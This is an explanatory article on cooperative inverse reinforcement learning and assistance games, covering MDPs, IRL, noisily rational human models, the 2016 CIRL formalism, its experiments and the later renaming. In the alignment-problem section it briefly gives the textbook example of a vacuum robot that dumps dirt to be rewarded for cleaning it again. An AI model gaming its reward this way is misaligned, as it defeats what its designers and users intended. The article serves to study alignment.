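# From cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to assistance games

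## Background: machines that must find out what people want

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that has to learn what a person wants while helping them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game in which a human and an assistant earn the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. Researchers later widened the idea and began calling such games assistance games. This work is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and it builds on older work on making decisions over time and inferring goals from behaviour.

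Much of the research comes from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, all Berkeley professors, supervised the doctorate of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who then took a post at MIT. Rohin Shah was a graduate student at CHAI and later joined DeepMind.

### Decisions with a known goal

The usual model of a task with several steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). Take a household machine whose only job is to make a person's morning coffee. Its MDP has five parts:

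- States, the situations the kitchen can be in. Here there are three: the water is cold, the water is hot, or the cup is full and the job is over.
- Actions: heat the water, pour the coffee, or wait.
- Transitions, which give the probability of each next state from the present state and the action. The kettle is old, so heating works nine times in ten.
- A reward, a number for each state and action. Pouring coffee with hot water earns 10 and everything else earns 0.
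- A discount factor, written γ, by which every step of delay multiplies a reward. With γ = 0.9, coffee one step from now is worth 9.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that, for each state, picks an action or assigns a probability to each action. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

In this kitchen, the best action with hot water is to pour, so that state has a value of 10. With cold water, heating leads to the hot state with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes nothing, so the value V of the cold state satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × V), which gives about 8.9. Waiting one step before heating would reduce this to 8.0. These last two numbers are Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. For tasks with too many states to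 solve this way, reinforcement learning approximates the optimal policy by trial and error.

A designer set the reward of 10 before the machine did anything. An MDP cannot represent the possibility that the designer chose the wrong number.

### Hidden goals and beliefs

Suppose now that the person sometimes wants tea, and the machine cannot directly observe which drink they want today. The reward depends on hidden reward parameters, written θ. Here θ has only two possible values, "coffee" and "tea", and the machine receives a reward of 10 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one.

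In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden from the decision maker. The decision maker receives observations that carry some information about the state, and keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden part. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) defines a policy as a mapping from beliefs to actions.

Bayes' rule says how an observation changes a belief. Say the person has wanted coffee on 70% of past mornings, so the machine starts with a belief of 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea. The person walks in and takes down the teapot. Someone who wants tea does that with probability 0.9, and someone who wants coffee does it, absent-mindedly, with probability 0.1. The new probability of tea is the share of all teapot mornings that are tea mornings:

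P(tea | teapot) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The belief has swung from 30% to 79% on one observed act, and the better action has changed from coffee to tea.

In the same example, hidden information changes the machine's best action. If the water is hot and the machine acts before the person has touched anything, its best choice is coffee, worth 7 on average. If it waits one step to see whether the person reaches for the teapot or the coffee filter, it will pick the right drink 90% of the time, which is worth 9, or 8.1 after the discount. Waiting is therefore better, even though the machine gets no reward for information itself. POMDPs take a lot of computation to solve because a solver has to account for both what each action accomplishes and what it will reveal, over a continuous range of possible beliefs.

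The calculation depended entirely on the figures 0.9 and 0.1. They make up a human model, a rule for how a person with given reward parameters will act. Researchers in an older field had already faced the question of where such a rule should come from.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the reinforcement learning problem of producing behaviour from a reward. It takes behaviour and a description of the environment, and looks for a reward that the behaviour would maximise. Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They intended IRL for teaching a machine a skill from an expert's demonstrations and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

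Learning a reward is more useful than simply copying behaviour because a reward carries over to new situations. A machine that has learned what someone was trying to do in one kitchen can make a new plan in another, where copying the person's original movements would not help. The method works at scale on narrow tasks. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field and its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%, and they know of no larger published application.

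Ng and Russell also found the difficulty that has occupied the field ever since, which they called degeneracy: a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal. They proved exactly which rewards belong to the set. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action a, and a₁ for the action that the observed policy takes. (Relabelling the actions lets it be a₁ in every state.) The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

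(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every state.

The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the observed policy. So the condition is that the action the person takes must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as any alternative would.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, since it makes all behaviour equally good. Doubling a reward that passes, or adding two that pass, produces another that passes. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the method, explains how Ng and Russell chose among these rewards. They preferred rewards with the largest gap between the observed action and the next best one, and among those, small rewards that are zero in most states. Both rules are sensible ways to break ties, but they provide no evidence about what the person wants.

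More data of the same kind does not settle which reward a person has. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out, Russell noticed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Someone who makes coffee every morning may like the taste or may only want the caffeine. Watching a lifetime of identical mornings will not show which, but seeing what they do when there is only decaffeinated coffee in the house might. Cao and colleagues made this idea precise for one class of problems, using the same person's behaviour in sufficiently different environments to reduce the ambiguity.

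Whether an algorithm needs to recover a person's true reward depends on its purpose. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish copying a skill, for which such a result is enough, from finding out what a person really wants, which requires getting the reward itself right.

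*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) puts a prior probability on every candidate reward, rather than choosing one, and updates these probabilities with each observed action. The result is a belief over θ, as in the tea example, which shows the remaining ambiguity that a single estimate would hide.

### The noisily rational human

The early algorithms assumed that the person acts optimally. Taken strictly, the assumption is fragile. An optimal coffee drinker never takes down the teapot, so a single absent-minded morning would have probability zero under the true reward, and Bayes' rule would discard that reward for good. The standard repair is to assume that people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose distribution has the same form. A person with reward parameters θ takes action a in state s with probability

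P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is pure chance, and as β grows the formula approaches perfect optimality.

The figures in the tea example follow if β = 1 and reaching for the right utensil is worth 2.2 more than reaching for the wrong one, which makes the odds exp(2.2) to 1, or about nine to one. Doubling β raises the odds to about 81 to one, and the same reach for the teapot then raises the probability of tea to 97% instead of 79%. At β = 0, the probability would stay at 30%. The machine's conclusions therefore depend heavily on how reliable its designers assumed people to be.

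Economists derived the same formula differently. In their models, Rawat and Rust explain, the person chooses optimally, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see, so the choices only look random. The ambiguity remains under either interpretation, because the frequencies of a person's choices reveal only differences between Q-values. One can always fit those frequencies perfectly, without explaining the choices, by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it.

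The more serious problem is that human error is systematic rather than random. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Shah gives the example of someone who prefers two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30, but who, when day 30 comes, takes the one chocolate instead of waiting another day for two. A Boltzmann model cannot represent a mistake that people make every time, so it will tend to infer that they wanted the outcome. Skalse and Abate add that no simple model will capture the real relation between preferences and behaviour, because a full account would require solving much of cognitive science.

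A machine cannot learn a person's biases along with their goal from behaviour alone, because a person who perfectly pursues one reward acts exactly like a person who does as badly as possible at the opposite reward. Shah and his co-authors still tried to learn both in 2019, using neural networks and simulated humans in small grid worlds. When they fitted a model of the human's planning and the reward together with no further assumptions, the pair reproduced the behaviour well, but optimising the learned reward earned about zero true reward on average. To do better, they had to assume either that the human was close to optimal or that some of the rewards were already known.

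### The alignment problem around 2015

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open their 2016 paper with that passage and call the difficulty of ensuring this the value alignment problem. They then give an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook of a reasonable-sounding reward that fails. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up, its optimal policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

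The robot in this story works perfectly, but its reward is wrong, and a more capable robot would only exploit the error faster. Omissions from a reward do as much damage as errors in it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) note in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a reinforcement learner is indifferent to anything its reward leaves out, so a designer must also specify everything the machine should not do.

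If people cannot write their values down correctly, a machine might be able to infer them from what people do. Many researchers in the mid-2010s had some version of this plan in mind. Shah says on AXRP that he used to think a superintelligent system would behave like an expected utility maximiser, so all that remained was to give it the right utility function, and IRL was the natural way to learn it. He no longer agrees with this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from the same plan in 2016, but objected that it has the machine adopt the human's desires as its own and assumes the human never tries to teach.

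The general form of the plan is reward learning, in which a system learns a reward function from human feedback and a separate process then maximises it. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes IRL in these two steps, with demonstrations as the feedback. Ratings, corrections or answers to questions can replace the demonstrations. The defining feature of reward learning is that the first step estimates the goal and the second treats that estimate as the goal.

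Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case. A model produces two outputs for the same request, and a person says which is better. Developers use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each output a score. The usual fitting rule is the Boltzmann formula with two options. If one output scores 2.2 higher than the other, the rule predicts that people will prefer it about 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to produce high-scoring outputs. By 2022 this had become the default way to train large language models to follow people's wishes.

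## The 2016 definition of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues opened their 2016 paper with two complaints about the plan of learning a person's reward by IRL and then maximising it.

One problem is whose reward the machine ends up pursuing. People's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee. A machine that infers this reward and adopts it as its own will try to get coffee for itself instead of bringing its owner a cup. The designer can easily fix this by giving the machine a permanent objective to earn reward for the human. Anything it learns about the human's reward function then only makes it better at that.

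The other complaint, which is harder to address, is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as though nobody were watching. But someone who wants the machine's help later has a reason to behave differently now. They might explain each step, point out where the spare coffee is, and say what to do if the pot stays on the heating plate too long. The machine might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a bad first cup under supervision. IRL leaves no room for any of this because one party acts and the other only watches.

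Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore modelled the situation as a game with two active players. Economists had long studied the similar principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs pay so that an employee will act in the employer's interest. Employees have their own desires, and good incentives have to account for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, however, that in AI the misalignment comes entirely from missing information, because anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it into the machine.

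### The game

A CIRL game is a tuple M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where H stands for the human and R, as a superscript, for the assistant. Most of its parts are familiar from the MDP, and the kitchen with coffee and tea can illustrate all of them:

- S is the set of world states, such as cold water, hot water and a full cup.
- A^H and A^R are the two players' actions. The human can reach for the teapot or the coffee filter, and the assistant can heat water, pour either drink or wait.
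- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) gives the probability of each next state, which now depends on what both players do.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, here "coffee" and "tea". The true θ does not change during the game.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward, say 10 when the assistant pours the drink that the human wants.
- P₀(s, θ) is the probability distribution of the starting state and θ. It includes the 70% chance that the human wants coffee.
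- γ is the discount factor.

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Both earn the reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), each sees the other's action, and T determines the next state.

The two players earn the same reward, but the assistant does not observe it during play. The assistant's policy takes only past states and actions as input, while the human's policy also takes θ. If the assistant could see the reward after pouring a cup of coffee, it would know at once whether the human wanted coffee and would have little need to interpret the human's behaviour.

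The value of a pair of policies is the expected sum of discounted rewards, averaged over the possible starting states and values of θ. An optimal pair has the highest value. This definition gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, without referring to either. A better-informed assistant will earn more reward for the human later, and the assistant receives the same reward. In research on optimal teaching, the teacher's objective is instead for the learner to learn efficiently. Some earlier models of assistance also had a hidden goal, but they treated the human as part of the environment, which gave the human no reason to teach.

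Both players also know P₀, the prior. The human needs it to predict what the assistant will conclude from a reach for the teapot, because that conclusion depends on what the assistant believed beforehand. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it strange for the human to know P₀, since the human already knows θ, and suggested treating P₀ simply as the assistant's initial belief.

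### Turning two players into one

Finding the best policies for a team whose members see different things is usually far harder than solving a POMDP. The general model is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which each player receives private observations. A player then has to consider what its partner may have seen, and what the partner thinks the player has seen. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000) that these problems are NEXP-complete for two or more players, even when the game has a fixed length, so no algorithm can solve all of them in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

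A CIRL game is one, because everything that happens during play is public and the only private information is θ, which the human observes once at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a method that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis had developed in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). The method introduces an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the players know. Because the coordinator does not know θ, it gives the human a decision rule that lists one action for each possible θ. It gives the assistant a single action.

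In the kitchen, the coordinator might give the human the rule "reach for the teapot if you want tea and the filter if you want coffee" and tell the assistant to wait. The human applies the rule to the drink they want today. The coordinator sees the action and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule.

In the earlier version of this example, the designers needed a human model and had to guess that a person who wants tea reaches for the teapot with probability 0.9. Here the coordinator chose the human's rule, so it knows the model exactly and the probabilities are 1 and 0. With this rule the assistant always pours the right drink, and waiting one step is worth 9, compared with 8.1 for the absent-minded human.

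Theorem 1 is the general result that, for any CIRL game, there is a POMDP with |S|·|Θ| hidden states in which a single decision maker can achieve the same reward as any pair of policies in the game. The kitchen has three world states and two drinks, so its POMDP has six hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state would also have to include everything each player had privately observed, and the number of such histories grows exponentially with the length of the game.

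Another reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the proof was either wrong or unclear. The proof relied on the assistant simulating the coordinator, whose choices include a rule for the human. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), makes this step clearer. The coordinator uses only public information, so either player can repeat its calculation. The assistant then carries out its own part, and the human applies the rule to the true θ. Conversely, the coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies by issuing the rules those policies imply, so the coordinator and the two players can do equally well.

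It follows that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends on the past only through the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. The human must know θ and keep track of the assistant's belief. The human can track this belief because they have seen everything the assistant has.

The reduced problem is still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Malik and colleagues, describes each of the coordinator's actions as a decision rule for the human paired with an action for the assistant. There are |A^H|^|Θ| possible decision rules, so there are |A^R|·|A^H|^|Θ| pairs. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives the example of a kitchen where each player has four actions and the human wants one of two recipes. There are 4 × 4² = 64 pairs (the dissertation mistakenly gives 32), compared with four actions for an assistant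 that takes the human's behaviour as fixed. With ten recipes, there would be more than four million pairs. The 2016 paper says the reduced problem "may still be very challenging". *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, regards the POMDP mainly as a theoretical tool and a basis for approximate methods.

The reduction also makes the strong assumption that the human follows the coordinator's rules and that the assistant knows this. An optimal policy pair is therefore the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human observed θ.

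### Learning from a demonstration

In many practical cases, a person first shows a robot what to do and then leaves it to work alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an apprenticeship game. It is a CIRL game in which the person and the robot take turns during a learning phase, and then only the robot acts during a deployment phase.

Their example is a small factory for office supplies. The human goes first and makes two items: two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The assistant then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The reward parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the human cares about paperclips relative to staples. Making p paperclips and q staples earns

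θp + (1 − θ)q.

The assistant starts out believing that every value of θ is equally likely. Rewards are not discounted, so the players' total reward is the sum of the rewards from the two turns.

The assistant's turn is the easier one to analyse. During deployment the human does nothing more, so the assistant's belief stays fixed. Its expected reward from any policy is the average of what that policy would earn under each possible θ, weighted by the belief. Since neither the policy nor the transitions depend on θ, the assistant can average the reward functions first and then maximise the result. By Theorem 2, the best deployment policy is the one that would be optimal if θ were equal to its mean under the belief. (Strictly, the assistant should use the mean reward function. This is the same as the reward at the mean θ when the reward is linear in θ, as it is here.)

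Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, and the assistant knows this. When it sees two staples, its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Making 90 staples is then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average, compared with 50 for a mixed batch and 15 for 90 paperclips, so the assistant makes 90 staples. It is still uncertain about θ, but it has no further chance to learn, so the spread of its belief no longer affects what it should do.

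Much of the earlier work on learning from demonstrations uses what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call demonstration by expert, in which the human takes whichever action earns the most immediate reward and ignores its effect on the assistant's belief. In this game, an expert makes two staples on the first turn if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5, all three options are worth 1, and the expert in the example makes one paperclip and one staple.

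With such a human, the assistant's best response is to use IRL to infer which values of θ would make the demonstration optimal, and then act on their mean. If the human makes two staples, θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so the assistant makes 90 staples. If the human makes two paperclips, the assistant makes 90 paperclips. Making one of each is optimal only if θ = 0.5. The assistant then makes 50 of each, because that earns 50, while 90 of either kind earns 45. IRL is thus a special case within the game, and is the right choice for the assistant if the human demonstrates like an expert.

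The question is whether a human who knows how the assistant will respond should go on demonstrating like an expert. These are the total rewards over both turns:

| Human makes | Assistant makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

A human with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly more than paperclips. The expert choice is to make two staples, which earns 1.02 on the first turn, and the assistant then makes 90 staples, which earn another 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the first turn earns 1, which is 0.02 less, but the assistant then makes a mixed batch worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

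The table also shows that making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446), and better than making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). Between these thresholds the human should make one of each, whereas an expert would do so only at θ = 0.5. An assistant that already knew θ would make a mixed batch when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9 (about 0.444 and 0.556). The human's choice therefore gives the assistant almost exactly the information it needs. The thresholds differ slightly only because making one of each gives the human a little less immediate reward than making two of the preferred item.

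This proves Theorem 3: in some apprenticeship games, the human's best response to an assistant that runs IRL is not an expert demonstration. In the example, a human with θ = 0.49 makes one of each, and the assistant wrongly infers that θ is exactly 0.5 but still makes the right batch. If the assistant accounts for the human's new policy, its belief is correctly uniform between the two thresholds, and its action stays the same. Neither player can then do better by changing policy alone.

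In this example, the total reward averaged over all values of θ rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because most people have preferences strong enough that the expert choice is the right one. The theorem shows that a gap can exist, but not how large it usually is.

The gap in this example also depends on the two players' different options, as a reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper suspected. If the assistant could make only two items, like the human, a mixed batch would never be worth more than the better of the other two, so the human would have no reason to ask for one. If the human could also make 50 of each or 90 of one kind, an expert demonstration would already reveal everything the assistant needed. Other differences between the phases can also create a gap. In the experiment that accompanies the theorem, the human and the assistant have the same moves but start from different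 places.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that designers should expect people who have used a learning robot for a while to adapt their demonstrations to it. A system that assumes it is seeing expert behaviour will then be wrong. But *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* suggests that on complicated robotic tasks, people may find it easier to give a near-optimal demonstration than an optimal lesson, because teaching requires them to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

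### The grid experiment

The office-supplies game is small enough to solve by checking every possibility. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed a way to find a good demonstration with less computation when rewards are linear in a set of features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as how close it is to some landmark, and θ lists how much the human values each one. Adding up the features along a path τ gives its feature counts, φ(τ). Two policies with the same expected feature counts have the same expected reward, whatever θ is.

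An assistant that runs this kind of IRL looks for a reward that would explain the feature counts it has observed. The human can therefore work backwards. They first calculate φ_θ, the average feature counts that the assistant would expect from someone with the true θ. They then choose the path that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward that the human earns along the way. The second is a penalty for differing from what the assistant expects of a person with these preferences, and η sets how much informing the assistant matters compared with earning reward. Ideally the penalty would measure how much reward the assistant later loses through its mistaken beliefs, but that would take a lot of computation, so the squared distance serves as a proxy.

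The test took place on a two-dimensional grid. Each feature was a smooth bump centred on a known location, and its weight in θ ranged from −1 to 1, so some locations attracted the human and others repelled them. In the first half of the game, the human steered a robot from the middle of the map while the assistant watched. The assistant then took control from a random position. The assistant used maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the human is noisily rational.

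The paper illustrates the difference with a picture of one run, on a map with two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better area and stays there, so the assistant learns little beyond where the maximum is. The instructive demonstration visits both areas, and the reward function that the assistant infers looks much more like the real one. An assistant that might start anywhere on the map benefits from knowing about both areas.

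Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeated the comparison with 500 randomly drawn rewards, using either 3 or 10 features, and gave both kinds of demonstrator the same rewards. Their main measure was regret, the difference between what the assistant could have earned if it had known θ and what it actually earned. They also measured how far the inferred reward was from the true one, and how far apart the behaviours that the two rewards predict were, using a standard distance between probability distributions called KL divergence. Hadfield-Menell later published the averages, where lower is better on every measure:

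| Demonstration | Features | Regret | KL divergence | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3 | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| Instructive | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Expert | 10 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| Instructive | 10 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

The instructive demonstrations did better throughout, and every difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). With three features, they removed almost all of the regret. With ten, they reduced regret by nearly three quarters, although the inferred reward remained almost as far from the truth as before. One short path apparently conveys the weights that matter most for the assistant's behaviour, even though it cannot convey all ten.

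The human in this experiment was a program that knew θ exactly, knew which learning algorithm the assistant was running, and computed its demonstration from the formula above. The results therefore show how much a well-informed teacher could gain, but provide no evidence that people teach this way. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted an experiment with real data before accepting that the model was useful in practice. Another asked whether the result came from allowing only one demonstration, which seems a reasonable doubt because an expert who gave several demonstrations from different starting points would also reveal more of the map.

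Some of the gap between the expert and the instructive demonstrator could also come from the expert not fitting the assistant's model of the human, rather than from a lack of teaching. The assistant modelled the human as noisy, but the simulated expert maximised reward without noise. The instructive demonstrator was built to match the assistant's model.

A follow-up experiment varied that human model by changing λ, a parameter of maximum-entropy IRL that plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann formula. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried values from about 0.001 to 10 and found that regret was lowest in the middle of that range.

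With a very low λ, the assistant learns almost nothing from what it sees. A very high λ also causes a problem, because many different rewards have the same optimal path. Someone who slightly prefers tea and someone who cannot stand coffee will both reach for the teapot if they are perfectly rational, so an assistant that expects perfection cannot tell them apart. An assistant that expects some mistakes will expect the person with the mild preference to reach for the coffee filter more often. A human who is trying to teach can use such differences to communicate how strong a preference is, which makes this assistant easier to inform than one that assumes no human error.

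### The coordination problem

The instructive human in the experiment knew how the assistant would interpret every path. In a CIRL game more generally, an action's meaning depends on both players' policies, and there may be several equally good ways to assign meanings. In the kitchen, reaching for the teapot could mean tea. It could equally mean coffee if both players used the reversed code and reaching didn't reduce their reward. Both codes would then be optimal, but if the human used one and the assistant the other, the assistant would pour the wrong drink every morning and earn no reward. If it ignored the human and always poured coffee, it would be right 70% of the time.

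Two players can each respond optimally to the other and still do worse than they could together. Hadfield-Menell proved this with a game in which a human either likes or dislikes lava, with equal probability, but has no direct way to show it during the learning phase. The human can choose among several equally good routes. If the human picks one at random, the assistant has no reason to infer anything from the choice, and if the assistant infers nothing, the human has no reason to choose carefully. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, although both would do better if one route signaled liking lava and another signaled disliking it.

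Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2016. They wrote that finding an optimal policy pair is not the same as solving a CIRL game, since a real assistant must deal with uncertainty about what its partner will do. Their reduction to a POMDP assumes that someone can program both players to follow an agreed policy, which they called "clearly infeasible in reality". They thought the computed policies might still help train people to be better teachers. They left for future research the question of how two independent players could arrive at policies that are best responses to each other.

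## How the name changed and the class of games grew

Researchers were studying machines that help a person with a hidden goal almost a decade before the CIRL paper. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) introduced the assistant POMDP, a model of an assistant that watches someone pursue an unknown goal and chooses actions that reduce the total cost of reaching it. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) introduced the name hidden-goal MDP.

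### Hidden goals without a second player

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) reused the 2007 title for a journal article that sets out the model in full. A hidden-goal MDP is a tuple ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩. S, T and R are the states, transitions and reward, A and A′ are the human's and the assistant's actions, and I_S and I_G give the probability of each starting state and goal. At the start of an episode, the human picks a goal from the finite set G, such as the folder for saving a file. The two then take turns. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the human does, and tries to maximise the human's total reward.

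Almost all of this reappears in the CIRL tuple, with θ in place of the goal. The tuple leaves out only π, the human's policy, which gives the probability of each human action for every state and goal. The policy need not be good, but it is part of the hidden-goal MDP's description, so only the assistant has a decision to make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of CIRL in which θ encodes a goal state, and said the key difference was that the hidden-goal MDP treats the human as part of the environment. It is not exactly a special case, since Fern and colleagues also let the transition probabilities depend on the goal, which the CIRL definition does not.

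Fern and colleagues proved that in the worst case the problem is as hard as a general POMDP, even though it has only one hidden quantity, which never changes during an episode. Deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when every action's outcome is certain. The proof uses an odd human who acts at random and reveals almost nothing about their goal until the episode is over.

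Real people are more informative than that, so Fern and colleagues also studied an easier version of the problem. The assistant has a helper action to match each action the human might take next. If it guesses right, the human accepts the help and the pair earns a bonus of 1. If it guesses wrong, the human ignores the help without penalty. An assistant that makes its best guess at each step, without planning ahead, earns less than one that knows the goal, but the average shortfall is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. With eight equally likely folders, the entropy is 3 bits, so the assistant misses at most three bonuses on average. In a test on a real folder-navigation task, where the assistant offered shortcuts to the folders it thought the user wanted, the general method compared favourably with a program that other researchers had written specifically for that task.

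### From CIRL to assistance games

CHAI still called the 2016 game CIRL in July 2018, when it announced a faster algorithm for the game in *Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan Publish Paper*. Russell's book for general readers, *Human Compatible* (2019), calls the same kind of game an assistance game.

The book proposes three principles for designing AI. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The machine should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. CIRL expresses these principles mathematically as the shared reward, the hidden θ, and the human's actions as evidence about θ. But the principles are broader than the 2016 definition, because they don't require a single human, fixed preferences, or people who know their own preferences perfectly.

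By the middle of 2020, research papers were using the name "assistance games". In June, *AvE* (2020) gave the CIRL definition under that name. A month later, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that assistance games were "also known as" CIRL games. Later that year, Shah and his co-authors compared "assistance" with reward learning. The first use of the phrase is hard to date, and nobody seems to have published a reason for the change.

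Authors also disagree about whether the two names mean the same thing. In a 2021 interview, Hadfield-Menell told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that CIRL is a subclass of assistance games and is meant to be the "simplest base case", the smallest possible extension of an MDP. He said that the real situation of people building advanced AI is an assistance game but not a CIRL game, because it involves many people, changing rewards and a great deal of partial information. He also calls CIRL the base case in his dissertation from the same year.

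Others treat CIRL as an earlier name for the whole idea. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit both Fern's group and Hadfield-Menell's with introducing assistance games, under the names hidden-goal MDPs and CIRL respectively. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also say that assistance games first appeared under the name CIRL. Hadfield-Menell himself co-wrote *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, which uses CIRL in this sense, a year before he rejected that usage.

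The wider sense is more useful because it gives a name to what all the variants have in common: an assistant acts for a human whose goal it does not fully know. It also helps readers avoid misapplying Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper, which reduces the game to a POMDP over the world state and θ. The theorem holds for every CIRL game but not for every assistance game, and someone who thinks the names are synonyms could easily assume it holds for both.

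### What the old name suggested

The solution to a CIRL game is a pair of policies, though the word "cooperative" in front of "inverse reinforcement learning" leads readers to expect a better way to infer a reward function. Chan, who began working on a variant of CIRL as an intern at CHAI in 2017, makes this point in *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*. He writes that the goal was a policy that properly assisted the human, rather than a correct reward for a separate policy to optimise.

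The 2016 grid experiment with ten features already showed the difference between inferring the reward accurately and being helpful. The teaching nearly failed when judged by the reward the assistant inferred, but it made the assistant much more helpful.

The old name also suggests that the assistant learns by watching. Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan that under IRL a person can use language only to show the system how they would like it to talk, not to describe what they want. In an assistance game, saying a sentence is an action like any other, and the sentence's meaning depends on why the human chose to say it.

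Some later assistance games involve no inference from behaviour. In the "delayed specification" games in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the human does nothing for a while and then communicates the entire reward function in a single turn. The assistant then faces an ordinary MDP. Before that turn, it should trade off expected reward against its ability to pursue whichever goal the human eventually announces.

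### A human who is still learning

CIRL assumes that the human knows θ from the start, but people sometimes choose something and then find they don't like it. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017), an undergraduate thesis, drops this assumption. Neither player knows θ at first, and the human learns it by experiencing the reward, which the assistant never sees.

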